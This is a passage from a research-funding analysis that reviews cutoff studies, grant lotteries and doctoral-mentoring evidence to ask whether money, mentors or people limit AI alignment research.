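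The comparison is unreliable if somebody can raise a favoured proposal's score to get it over the cutoff. The usual check is to count the applicants at each score. If the cutoff is 70 and most scores have about 20 applicants, but 69 has only 5 and 70 has 35, reviewers have probably raised the scores of some who would have narrowly missed. Benavente and colleagues found no such bunching in Chile. Another check is to estimate the grant's "effect" on something it can't have changed, such as papers published before the application. That estimate should be close to zero.

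### When the cutoff only changes the odds

Funders seldom follow their scores exactly. Staff may skip a proposal, some winners turn the money down, and losers can apply again and win. Economists then use a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in output by the jump in the probability of funding:

effect of a grant = (jump in output) / (jump in the probability of funding)

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants just above the cutoff end up with a grant, compared with 30 of 100 just below it. The group above publishes 460 papers and the group below publishes 420. The group above therefore has 50 more grants and 40 more papers, or 0.8 more papers per additional grant.

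The comparison works only if being above the cutoff affects output through the grant alone. If rejection also discourages applicants, the estimate counts that discouragement as part of the grant's effect. The estimate also applies only to applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they fell, which excludes anyone who would have reapplied and won after a rejection. It is also less reliable when crossing the cutoff barely changes the probability of funding. If the probability rises by 0.1, a chance difference of 0.2 papers between the groups would shift the estimate by two papers per grant, compared with 0.4 papers if the probability rises by 0.5.

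### About one extra paper at the NIH

The best-known use of this comparison is a study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) used applications from 1980 to 2000 for two kinds of award. Postdoctoral fellowships pay a recent doctoral graduate's salary for up to three years. Standard research grants, known as R01s, pay for a project and averaged $1.7 million. The final sample had 13,462 fellowship applications and 54,742 research grant applications.

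Each institute within the NIH funds applications until its budget runs out, so there is no single cutoff and applicants can't know in advance what score they will need. Jacob and Lefgren reconstructed each cutoff as the score of the last application that would have won if the institute had strictly followed the ranking. For fellowships, meeting the cutoff raised the chance of an award by 34 percentage points. Research grant applicants could reapply, so 24% of those who missed the cutoff eventually got funding, compared with 96% of those who met it.

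Either award led to about one extra publication over the next five years. This was a rise of about 20% for fellowship applicants, who otherwise published four to five papers, and about 7% for research grant applicants, who otherwise published about 14. The fuzzy estimate for research grants was 0.85 papers, with a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.77, so the true effect could be zero but is unlikely to be as large as three. Neither award clearly increased citations.

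The research grant estimate did not fully pass the check on earlier output. Applicants who won because they scored just well enough had published 5.5 fewer papers in the previous ten years than comparable losers, so the estimate is probably too low. An ordinary regression that adjusts for scores and past papers gave 1.18 papers, which is probably too high because the regression can't adjust for everything reviewers noticed. Jacob and Lefgren treat the two estimates as likely bounds, and even the upper one is small for $1.7 million.

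### Where did the rejected applicants find money?

The effect may be small because extra money does little for a researcher who already runs a laboratory. It may also be small because of displacement. Jacob and Lefgren describe a market with many funders who look for the same thing and know how good each researcher is. If one rejects a strong applicant, another funds that applicant because its money would achieve more there than with someone who already has a grant. The rejected applicant then publishes about as much as the winner, even if neither could have worked without money.

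Jacob and Lefgren looked for this other money. Research grant winners received about $22,000 less from the National Science Foundation over five years than losers did, a tiny difference next to $1.7 million. They then sampled 500 researchers and read the acknowledgements in two papers by each. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding. Losers' papers were less likely to list the NIH but no less likely to list at least one funder. So co-authors, universities and smaller funders may have kept the projects going. But the sample includes only people who published, so it misses anyone who stopped for lack of money.

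Other funding doesn't fully make up for a lost grant. *Science, Interrupted* studies laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed temporarily because of renewal delays. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to staff, and laboratories cut less when the scientist had other grants.

Under displacement, a small effect means that money wasn't scarce for the applicants near the cutoff, but it could still be scarce for the field. Suppose two funders each award ten grants, and 30 applicants could make good use of one. Someone who narrowly misses at the first funder wins a grant from the second and pushes out a third person. A cutoff study would find that the first funder's grants have no effect, even though ten good applicants remain unfunded and closing that funder would leave ten more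 without support. Jacob and Lefgren similarly caution that the NIH's budget may add to total research even if no single award near the cutoff matters much to its recipient.

Fellowships are a partial test of this account. Jacob and Lefgren note that the NIH fellowship is often a new researcher's main or only funding, while an established scientist can draw on several grants. Displacement would therefore predict the larger percentage effect for fellows. But some people do research only if they receive a fellowship, and the estimates suggest that fellowships raised the chance of publishing anything.

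### Countries with fewer funders

If displacement explains the small NIH effect, grants should have a larger effect where rejected applicants have no other source of funding. Chile came close to this from 1988 to 1997, when FONDECYT was practically the only national source of money for basic research. Benavente and colleagues found that a grant added about two papers over six years, a period in which unsuccessful applicants averaged 3.1. Their fuzzy regression discontinuity estimate was between three and six papers. The grants were around $50,000, a small fraction of an NIH award.

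One reason to discount the Chilean result is that the comparison group leaves out rejected applicants who won a FONDECYT grant later, and these were probably among the more able. The group of winners leaves out anyone who won again within six years, which biases the result in the opposite direction, but nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out. Another reason is that FONDECYT required winners to show that they had submitted a paper to an indexed journal before it would close a project. Winners published more papers, but their citations per paper did not increase, so some of the extra papers may have been written mainly to satisfy this rule.

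The collapse of Soviet science is a more extreme case. Public research money largely disappeared after 1991, and many scientists went unpaid. In 1993, a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists. To move quickly, it accepted any applicant with three papers in approved journals since 1988, subject to a few declarations about income and plans. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists on either side of this cutoff. For example, a physicist with one paper in 1988 and two in 1992 could qualify, but not if the first paper had come out in 1987.

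Having the earliest of the three papers date from 1988 or later raised a scientist's chance of a grant by about 15 percentage points and their output from 1994 to 1997 by about 0.4 papers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 2.6 additional papers per grant. Ganguli's full regression gave 1.9. Scientists who had just missed published 1.7 papers, so a grant more than doubled output. A grant also raised the share of scientists still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. Ganguli estimated the cost at about $100 per additional paper.

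The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the foundation had destroyed the original applications, so Ganguli had to match names to a publication database. If she missed some grants, the true jump in funding was larger than 15 points and the effect of each grant was smaller. In a separate analysis that tracked the scientists nearest the cutoff over time, merely qualifying for the money raised publication by about 20% a year. That figure includes people who qualified but never applied, so it should be lower than the effect of receiving a grant.

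The comparison between Moscow and the rest of the former Soviet Union is more informative than the overall figure, because the grant, the year and the rule were the same in both. The grant had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in research in Moscow, where other funders and foreign organisations were easier to reach. Outside Moscow, it had a large effect on whether they stayed, and its effect on output lasted longer. This is consistent with displacement, but the difference could also arise because $500 bought less in Moscow and the city offered more jobs outside science.

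### Two Dutch funders and New Zealand

Evidence from other rich countries is less consistent. Lanser and van Dalen found no clear effect in STW's open programme, where all fields of technology compete. A grant there added an estimated 0.75 papers over four years, with a standard error of 1.2. In STW's thematic programmes, which target particular research areas, a grant added about six papers. Applicants to both asked for around €400,000, so grant size can't explain the difference. The thematic result rests on only 219 applications, and Lanser and van Dalen don't settle on a cause. STW may have picked promising areas, or the thematic applicants, who had published less beforehand, may have had more to gain.

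Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *Getting off to a flying start?*, studied another Dutch scheme, the Rubicon grant, which pays for up to two years abroad soon after a doctorate. Applicants can try only once, so reapplication doesn't complicate the comparison. The grant had no statistically significant effect on papers, citations, co-authors or the chance of leaving academia. Non and colleagues suggest that rejected applicants found other ways to start a career. But their estimate of 1.1 extra papers in five years has a 95% interval from about −1 to 3. Rejected applicants near the cutoff averaged 9.5 papers, so the interval includes an effect of 20%, like that of the NIH fellowships.

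*The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) examined New Zealand's Marsden Fund. It adjusted for how the fund's panels had ranked each proposal instead of looking for a jump in output at the cutoff. Funding was associated with 6–15% more papers for research teams and 3–5% more a year for individuals. Among proposals that reached the second round, the panels' rankings did not predict later success, which makes it a little less likely that the winners did better because the panels had picked the best teams.

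| Grant | Other funders open to losers | Extra papers per grant | Rise over losers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH research grant | Many | About 1 in five years | 7% |
| NIH fellowship | Fewer | About 1 in five years | 20% |
| STW, open programme | Probably several | 0.75 in four years, not significant | 3% |
| STW, thematic programmes | Probably several | 6 in four years | 39% |
| Rubicon | Probably several | 1.1 in five years, not significant | 11% |
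| FONDECYT | Almost none in Chile | About 2 in six years | 60% |
| Soros grant, former USSR | Almost none | 1.9 in four years | 112% |

The largest percentage effects come from the two places with the fewest other funders, although the STW thematic programmes are a clear exception. Seven grants that also differ in size, period, field and career stage can't prove the pattern, and the same number of extra papers is a larger percentage increase where earlier output was low. Still, the contrast within the former Soviet Union points the same way, and Ganguli similarly concludes in the published version of her study that money has high returns when it is scarce relative to the number of capable scientists. Alignment research would be in that situation if the first hypothesis, a shortage of money, were true.

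### What a near miss does to a career

A count of papers over five years misses most of the loss when a rejected researcher gives up, since that person might have worked, and later supervised others, for thirty more years. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed early-career applicants for NIH research grants. One near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system. Some of these applicants may have moved to other funders or to industry, so disappearing from the NIH system doesn't necessarily mean leaving research.

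Over the next ten years, the papers of narrowly rejected applicants who carried on had substantially more impact than those of the narrow winners. Selection could explain part of this. If 90 people would each produce ten good papers and another ten would each produce two, the average is 9.2. When the weaker ten leave, the average rises to ten without anyone having improved, while total output falls from 920 to 900. Wang and colleagues conclude that selection doesn't explain the whole difference and that the setback itself seems to have improved the work of those who persisted. This is not a case for rejecting more applicants, because the average among those who remain can rise while the field shrinks.

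Success in one round also affects later rounds. Bol and colleagues (2018) found that narrow winners in a large funding programme later received more than twice as much money as narrow losers. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, this happened because winners had more resources for further applications and losers stopped competing. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that British researchers who won an early-career grant later had more research income than those who didn't, but no better academic output overall. Among women, however, winners did better on citations.

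These findings suggest that displacement is less complete for young researchers than for established ones. They also make the cost of a result harder to estimate. At the NIH, research grant winners received $649,000 more from the agency in years six to ten than losers did. A paper that appears eight years after an award may be due as much to the later money as to the original grant, so a funder who counts only the first award will underestimate the cost of each extra paper.

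Departures are hard to measure, as the Rubicon figures show. Among applicants near the cutoff, 14% of losers and 6% of winners stopped publishing within five years. When Non and colleagues adjusted for rank, the gap was 5.7 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. With a wider bandwidth it was 6.5 points and significant, but another measure, whether applicants had published after 2017, showed no effect.

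### What a cutoff study can't tell a funder

The estimate applies only to applicants at the cutoff. The strongest applicants might do excellent work with or without the grant, or they might benefit from it most. A fund that accepts 38% of proposals, as STW did, would have to accept 76% to double its grants, and most of the new recipients would come from far below the old cutoff.

Doubling a budget could also raise pay and use up mentors' time, while one more grant barely affects either, so the money might buy much less than the study suggested. It might also buy more, as in the example with two funders and 30 applicants, where one additional grant at the cutoff appears to have no effect but ten would put ten more people to work.

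Losers may also benefit from applying. Non and colleagues cite work by Ayoubi and others on a scheme for joint projects, where applying raised output whether or not applicants won, perhaps because writing the proposal brought them new collaborators. Comparing winners with losers can't detect a benefit that both received. If losers go on to write papers with winners, the comparison will also understate what the grant achieved.

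The method works least well where staff override the scores. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), who studied the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, warned that many science funders leave too much to the discretion of programme staff for regression discontinuity to fit. The fuzzy version can handle some overrides because it uses only the part of the funding decision that follows from the score. But as overrides become more common, the jump in the probability of funding at the cutoff shrinks and the estimate becomes erratic. Jacob and Lefgren dropped 5,089 research grant applications from institutes and years in which more than a tenth of the decisions departed from the ranking, so their result describes the parts of the NIH that followed the scores most closely. The method cannot be used at all when a grantmaker reads a proposal, talks to the applicant and decides without a score.

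### Reading a result for alignment

Suppose an alignment fund kept applicants' scores and someone estimated the effect of its grants. The three hypotheses predict different outcomes for applicants who just missed the cutoff.

| Effect at the cutoff | If money is scarce | If mentors are scarce | If people are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Expected, because losers can't do the work unpaid | Possible if the grant secures a mentor's time, perhaps at another researcher's expense | Unlikely, because employers would hire the losers |
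| Small | Possible if many losers find another funder | Expected if winners have money but little supervision | Expected if most losers soon find a post |
| Close to zero | Possible if nearly all losers find another funder and push others out | Expected if nobody can work without a mentor and the grant doesn't provide one | Expected if nearly all losers soon find a post |

A large effect would be the most informative result because it would be strong evidence against a shortage of people. But it would not show whether money or mentors are in short supply. If a grant lets someone take a good mentor's last opening, it benefits the winner greatly but adds little to the field.

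The meaning of a large effect would also depend on why the fund stopped at that score. If the budget ran out, the effect would mean that more money would have produced more research. If the fund had money left but thought the rejected applicants' work was too weak, the effect would suggest that its bar was too high, or that papers are a poor measure of what it wanted.

A small effect is compatible with all three hypotheses, but what the rejected applicants did next would help distinguish them. If they moved straight into alignment jobs that had been vacant, people were scarce. If they took grants that would otherwise have gone to others, money may still have been scarce. If they left the field and the funded applicants produced little, the funded applicants probably lacked something besides money, such as supervision.

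The effect of a grant may well differ between applicants to the same fund. A rejected machine learning engineer can perhaps do similar work at an AI company. An independent alignment theorist depends on philanthropy and has few other funders to turn to. If the pattern in the other sciences holds, a grant should make a larger difference to the theorist than to the engineer, and an average over both would hide that gap.

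## What grant lotteries can and cannot measure

A cutoff study relies on the assumption that applicants just above the line are about as able as those just below it. A fair lottery doesn't need that assumption, because its winners and losers are alike on average in everything that happened before the draw, including qualities no reviewer noticed. Most funders that use chance run a partial lottery, in which reviewers screen the proposals and a draw decides among those they judge fundable.

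The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over up to two years for untested ideas in health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. Applicants send six pages, and the reviewers don't see their names. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. A proposal with at least two yes votes enters the pool. Staff then use a spreadsheet to give each proposal in the pool a random number, and fund the proposals in ascending order until the budget runs out.

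From 2013 to 2019 the Council received 394 applications. Panels turned down 308. Of the 86 that reached the pool, 56 won and 30 lost. In 2016 and 2018 the Council had enough money for every fundable proposal, so those rounds had no losers to compare with the winners.

Other funders leave less to chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only to break ties between applications that reviewers can't separate. Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery* describes a Volkswagen Foundation programme in which a panel picks the strongest proposals for half of the money and a draw allocates the rest. The University of Leeds did something similar with a small internal fund. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) reports that six of the fund's 26 new applications met all the criteria and were funded directly. Another six fell short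 on one criterion and entered a draw for the single remaining award.

A German foundation that funds innovation in higher education held its lottery before peer review instead of after it. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that in 2024 the foundation received about 5,800 eligible outlines of at most 1,500 characters, drew 500 by lot, and asked only those applicants for a full proposal. Reviewers then chose 152 projects.

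These designs produce evidence about different people. A full draw covers everyone the reviewers would accept, while a tie-break covers roughly the same narrow band as a cutoff study. A scheme that funds the best proposals directly can't show how much difference the money makes to those applicants. Leeds reserved the right to repeat its draw if the result favoured already privileged groups. It didn't need to, but if staff can rerun a draw until they like the outcome, the winners are no longer a random sample.

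### Does money help, and do panels choose well?

The question of whether lotteries "work" conflates whether a grant raises its recipient's output with whether a panel picks better projects than chance does. Researchers study the first by comparing the winners and losers of the same draw, and the second by comparing projects a panel chose with projects a draw chose. All the projects in the second comparison are funded, so it can't show what they would have produced without the money.

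Only the comparison of winners with losers gives direct evidence on whether money is the constraint. Comparing panel selection with random selection is relevant to a different scarce input, grantmakers' time, because a funder that could choose by lottery without losing quality would need less of it.

*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the New Zealand draws to estimate the effect of money. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers a year as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

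The interval for papers runs from a third fewer to 39% more. It includes both no effect and the rises of 7% and 20% that Jacob and Lefgren found for the two NIH awards, so the trial doesn't prove that the grants did nothing. The 60% rise in Chile lies outside the interval, so the trial is some evidence against an effect that large in New Zealand. Philip Clarke, one of the trial's authors, called the results inconclusive in an announcement by HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, and described the trial as a proof of concept.

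The measure may also be a poor fit for these grants. A two-year project on an untested idea might produce one important paper or a useful failure, and some of its papers would appear after the follow-up ended.

### How many grants would a clear answer take?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose two groups of *n* projects each, with outcomes that vary by a standard deviation *s*, and a true difference *d* between the groups' averages. The difference a study observes will vary by chance, with a standard error of s√(2/n). Researchers usually count a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if there were no effect. To pass that mark 90% of the time, the true difference must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it, because 90% of a normal distribution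 lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. So

d = (1.96 + 1.28) · s · √(2/n)

and, solving for *n*,

n = 2 · (1.96 + 1.28)² / (d/s)²

Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations requires *n* = 2 × 10.5 / 0.16 ≈ 131.2, or 132 projects in each group after rounding up. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many, about 525 per group.

The same reasoning shows how small the New Zealand trial was. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.19 on the logarithm of the ratio. If output varied as much, the follow-up was as long and the same share of applicants won, a trial with 90% power would need these numbers:

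| An effect as large as that of | Rise in papers | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| NIH research grants | 7% | About 7,000 |
| NIH fellowships | 20% | About 960 |
| FONDECYT grants in Chile | 60% | About 145 |
| Soros grants in the former USSR | 112% | About 57 |

A study of 88 researchers would have had 90% power to detect only the last of these effects. Detecting an effect like that of the NIH fellowships with the same power would take more people than the roughly 600 McAleese counted in technical AI safety.

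Comparing a lottery with a panel takes more applicants still. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked through an imaginary trial at a large British funder of health research. Half of the borderline proposals would go to a committee as usual, and half into a draw. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in patient benefit, the trial would need 132 funded projects in each arm. If a fifth of applications succeed, that means 660 applications per arm and 1,320 in all. The funder's panels would supply about 180 suitable proposals a year, so recruitment alone would take 7.3 years. Because new treatments are slow to reach patients, Stafford and colleagues put the final results at around year 17.

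A trial of whether money helps can be much smaller, because the losers also count as data. With the same success rate and target, a draw among about 410 applicants would be enough, with 82 winners and 328 losers.

Even 1,320 applications may be too few to compare a lottery with a committee. The winners of a fair draw are, on average, as good as the pool they come from, so a lottery could beat a committee by 0.4 of a standard deviation on the same pool only if the committee chose much worse than chance. It's more plausible that the committee does somewhat better than chance, by an amount that depends on how well its ranking predicts results. If the correlation between ranking and results is *r* and the committee funds the top fifth of applications, its choices will average about 1.4*r* standard deviations above the pool. A correlation of 0.29 would produce a difference of 0.4, but a correlation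 of 0.1 would produce only 0.14, and the trial would then need over 10,000 applications, or some 60 years of recruitment at the same funder.

A funder can estimate some effects of a lottery without a trial. It can simulate the draw and compare the simulated winners' universities or backgrounds with those of the people its panel chose. The simulation can't measure effects on research output, because a project that wins only in the simulation never takes place.

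### Who applies, and what gets funded

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery since 2022. Its Fellows first check each application against a quality threshold, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports about 70% more applicants than before. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% of applications to 19%, and from 11% of awards to 17%. Most of the gain in awards probably came from the change in who applied, since their share of awards was still nearly as far below their share of applications as before. These are comparisons over time, so something other than the lottery may have contributed.

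The Academy has extended the trial to 2028 because three years were too short to judge research results. The latest round had over 1,100 applications, which would put roughly 660 people into the draw, more than seven times as many as the New Zealand trial followed. Barnett and Clarke are analysing the data, and their results should be far more informative about whether small grants raise output.

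The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) gives up to €175,000 for two years of high-risk research through its 1000 Ideas programme. Its board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury picks those worth funding, and a draw decides among some of them. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less for winning and the novelty of their earlier work mattered more.

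A fair draw would weaken the link with past citations, but it can't favour novelty, because winners are picked at random. If novel researchers won more often, either the board and jury had put more of them into the pool or they won by chance in a small number of draws. Vingre and colleagues treat these results as only indicative, since few proposals reached the draw.

Citations to 1000 Ideas projects also varied more than citations to FWF's ordinary grants, which fits the programme's aim of funding risky research. But the programme asks for risky ideas and hides applicants' names, so citations would probably have varied more even without a lottery. After the award, winners' work became more novel than that of unfunded applicants. Most of those applicants had failed the screening, though, so this doesn't compare winners and losers of a draw. FWF has said it will keep the programme, with partial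 randomisation as an option, if its budget allows.

### Does chance waste what reviewers know?

Some researchers object to lotteries on principle. Nauta (2026), in *Lottery proposals*, argues that science will suffer as funders discourage expert judgement. There is fairly good evidence that reviewers know something about the work they reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, examined 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and asked which it should have taken if it had accepted 10% more papers. Those with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw from the rejected papers. With room for only 1% more, the advantage was 10.7 points.

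This comparison makes lotteries look worse than most would be in practice, because Wang drew from all the rejected papers, including weak ones, while funders draw from proposals that have passed a screen. Wang also could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

Grant panels seem to be much less certain near the cutoff. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. At the US NIH's heart and lung institute, panel rankings barely predicted which of 6,873 grants would lead to a paper in the top 10% by citations. When one grant led to such a paper and another didn't, the panel had ranked the more successful one higher 52% of the time. That figure covers only funded proposals, so it understates how well panels recognise bad ones. The institute later used stimulus money to fund 165 grants below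 its usual cutoff, and their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above it.

Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that many people interviewed by evaluators in Austria said competitive funding already contains "hidden randomness". But in *A randomized trial of fellowships for early career researchers*, Clarke, Herbert and colleagues (2016) had two independent panels judge the same 60 applications and found high reliability. Both panels could still have been wrong about who would do good research, but their decisions in that scheme were clearly not random. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest where a funder has checked that its own reviewers can't tell which proposals are better.

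### What applicants think, and what they save

In New Zealand, 63% of the applicants who answered a survey found the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't. For other types of grant, 40% supported a lottery and 37% didn't. Winners were much more supportive than applicants the panels had rejected. Only 39% of those invited replied, so the balance of opinion is uncertain. The German applicants split almost evenly between holding the draw first and ordinary review.

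Grant lotteries don't seem to deter many people, given the rise in applications at the British Academy. At Leeds, though, three of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire said the lottery had put them off, and none said it had attracted them. If strong researchers with other options avoid lotteries, a comparison of winners and losers will cover those with fewer options, for whom a grant probably matters more.

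One argument for lotteries is that they save applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model grant applications as a contest. As awards become scarcer, researchers put more effort into each proposal, and much of that effort produces no science. In a lottery, they compete only for a place in the draw. That place is worth less when there are fewer awards, so they have less reason to keep adding effort. However, the projects a lottery funds are less valuable on average.

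But 75% of New Zealand's respondents said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent applying, presumably because they still had to persuade a panel. The German scheme avoids this by drawing lots before anyone writes a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost €4.2 million in staff time in 2024, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary review of the same demand. But if applying raises output, as Ayoubi and others found for joint projects, some of the time lotteries save would have been productive.

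### When losers find other money

A lottery makes winners and losers alike at the time of the draw, but losers can still get funding later. Losers of the Explorer draw can apply again, and they can go to other funders, as Jacob and Lefgren suggested rejected NIH applicants do. If they get funded, comparing them with winners measures the effect of winning a particular grant, which may be much smaller than the effect of having money.

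If some lottery losers get grants from other funders, a funder that tracks the losers can correct for this by dividing the difference in output between winners and losers by the difference in the share of each group that has a grant, as in a fuzzy cutoff study. It can't correct in the same way for the people who missed out on those other grants because a loser got them, since they never entered the lottery.

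### What a draw for money leaves out

Suppose a grant lottery shows that each $100,000 grant adds one paper. Money is the binding constraint only if spending the same $100,000 on supervision or on recruiting new researchers would have added less. The lottery can't show this because it didn't vary supervision or recruitment.

A result near zero would be as ambiguous as it is in a cutoff study. A funder could test whether a lack of supervision was the reason by recording before the draw which applicants already had a mentor, and estimating the effect of money separately for those with and without one. If only the mentored group gained, a lack of supervision would be the likely obstacle for the rest, although the lottery doesn't assign mentors and applicants who have one may simply be better. Detecting a difference between the effects in two equal halves of a sample also takes about four times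 as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

The draw is even less informative about people, because it includes only those who applied and passed the screen. The British Academy attracted extra applicants, but many of them may have been established researchers who would otherwise have applied elsewhere. To learn whether money brings anyone new into a field, a funder would need to know what applicants were doing before they applied.

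Competition for mentors can also make a grant look more productive than it is. For example, 40 people might apply for 20 grants when mentors have 20 places. If the mentors take the winners, who can work full-time and write two papers each, and the losers write none, the lottery shows a gain of two papers per grant. But without the fund, the mentors might have given all 20 places to people on university salaries, and the field would have produced the same 40 papers. A funder could detect this by randomising budgets across whole research areas that don't share mentors and comparing each area's total output. The *n* in the power formula would then be the number of research areas, and a trial on the scale Stafford and colleagues describe would need 264 of them.

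## How many researchers one mentor can train

Grant lotteries don't change supervision, so testing whether mentors are the scarce input requires other evidence. Mentors can be the scarce input only if good mentors make their students better researchers than they would otherwise have become, and if students benefit less as their mentor takes on more of them. If mentors made no difference, a programme could drop them and just pay stipends, while one good mentor could train the whole field if taking on more students didn't reduce the benefit to each.

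Hiring managers say supervisors are scarce, but their reports don't measure either effect. The best available measurements come from doctoral programmes, because universities record who supervised whom and databases record what the students later published.

### Strong mentors attract strong students

Suppose a department has a famous adviser and an ordinary one, with ten students each. Whoever supervised them, ten of the students would publish three papers each and the other ten would publish one each. If the stronger ten all choose the famous adviser, that adviser will seem to add two papers per student.

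This sorting can also hide how much a large group reduces each student's output. A sought-after mentor has more students and can choose them from better applicants. Suppose each extra student reduces the output of every other student by a tenth of a paper, but a mentor with five students recruited people who would each write half a paper more than the students of a mentor with two, if the groups were the same size. Students in the larger group will still average 0.2 papers more.

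*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) examines both problems using data on about 8,000 people who earned economics doctorates at eight elite US universities. The 5,676 who graduated between 1994 and 2017 published an average of 1.56 articles in a set of 137 leading journals in the six years after their degree, and about half published none in those journals.

In comparisons between individual students, advisers seem to matter a great deal. Each additional paper that a student's advisers had published, on average, in the previous five years was associated with 0.12 more papers by the student, an increase of about 7%. When the advisers' earlier students had averaged one more paper each, the new student published 0.43 more. After controlling for these two measures, the number of other students the advisers had recently supervised made almost no difference.

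### What averaging by school removes

To deal with sorting, Angrist and Diederichs stopped comparing students within a department and compared averages for whole cohorts:

R̄ = τD̄ + γ + δ + error

Here R̄ is the average number of papers by a school's graduates in a given period, and D̄ is the average of some adviser characteristic, such as recent publications. The terms γ and δ remove anything common to all schools in that period or constant at one school across periods. The coefficient τ is the effect of interest. Cohorts are grouped in threes because a single year at one school has too few students for a stable average.

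In the invented department, students average two papers each, however they and the advisers pair up. If the famous adviser had no effect on students' output, the average stays at two after the adviser leaves. If the adviser had been adding a paper to each of ten students' records, the average would have been 2.5 and would fall to two. The school average therefore changes with advisers' effects on their students, but not with how students and advisers chose each other.

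Most of the apparent adviser effects weakened in this comparison. The effect of an adviser's past students' success was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate was still positive and imprecise. The advisers' own research still had an effect, about 0.16 papers by the student for each paper by the advisers. When a school hired advisers with outstanding records of successful students from other schools, its graduates did little better than before.

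The method removes sorting within a school, but a department that hires a star may then attract better applicants. That would make advisers look more useful than they are, so even the 0.16 could be too high.

### Do larger cohorts do worse?

Angrist and Diederichs also asked what happens to a school's total output when it trains more people. Their equation was

T = γ + δ + κ₁n + κ₂n² + error

where T is the number of papers by the whole cohort and n is its size. If students crowd each other out, κ₂ should be negative, because each further student then adds less than the one before.

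Each extra student added 1.4 to 1.6 papers, about the same as the average student produces. The estimates of κ₂, which measures how this contribution changes as cohorts grow, were small and not significantly different from zero. Taken at face value, one estimate implies that an extra student adds about 0.26 fewer papers in a cohort of 40 than in a cohort of 20. Adjusting for permanent differences between schools reduces that drop to 0.06. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that these departments have plenty of spare advising capacity and could produce more research simply by admitting more students.

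The slack may exist partly because advising is unevenly spread. The busiest tenth of advisers account for about half of all advising relationships, and the least busy half account for under a tenth. A department can therefore take ten more students without overloading anyone, provided that the less busy advisers are willing and good enough.

The result also suggests that applicants who narrowly missed admission are nearly as good as those admitted. MIT's economics department accepted 38 of 794 applicants in 2014 and 27 of 895 in 2024. Over the decades, the eight universities have become more selective and spent more on each student, yet output per graduate has changed little since 1989. If alignment programmes are no better at predicting success, many of the people they reject would do about as well as those they accept.

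But the equation doesn't hold the number of advisers fixed. If a department hired professors as it expanded its intake, output could rise in proportion to enrolment even if each adviser was already at capacity. Constant returns across a whole programme are therefore weaker evidence about a single mentor's capacity than they seem.

### Large groups in the laboratory sciences

Evidence from chemistry, neuroscience and physics suggests the opposite. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) tracked 309,654 scientists using a crowd-sourced record of who supervised whom. Xing and colleagues defined a student's group as all of the mentor's trainees who graduated within five years of that student. For each graduation year, they compared the quarter of students from the largest groups with the quarter from the smallest.

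Xing and colleagues counted a student as having "survived" in academia if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30–40% lower among students from large groups. Students whose mentors published more also survived less often. Both patterns remained when the researchers matched students on their own early publications, their mentor's record and other characteristics. The published version of the study came out in 2025. According to NERDS, the Copenhagen research group that hosted the lead author, the pattern holds at institutions of different prestige.

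Among students who stayed, those from large groups went on to train more students and receive more citations a year than those from small groups. Selection may partly explain this, as with the scientists who carried on after a narrow rejection by the NIH. When students who left are also counted, those from small groups had more citations in all three fields.

Missing records could exaggerate the gap in survival. Volunteers may be more likely to record an obscure mentor's one famous student than the three who went into industry, which would make that mentor's group look small and very successful. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the database has gaps, and they chose the three fields with the best coverage.

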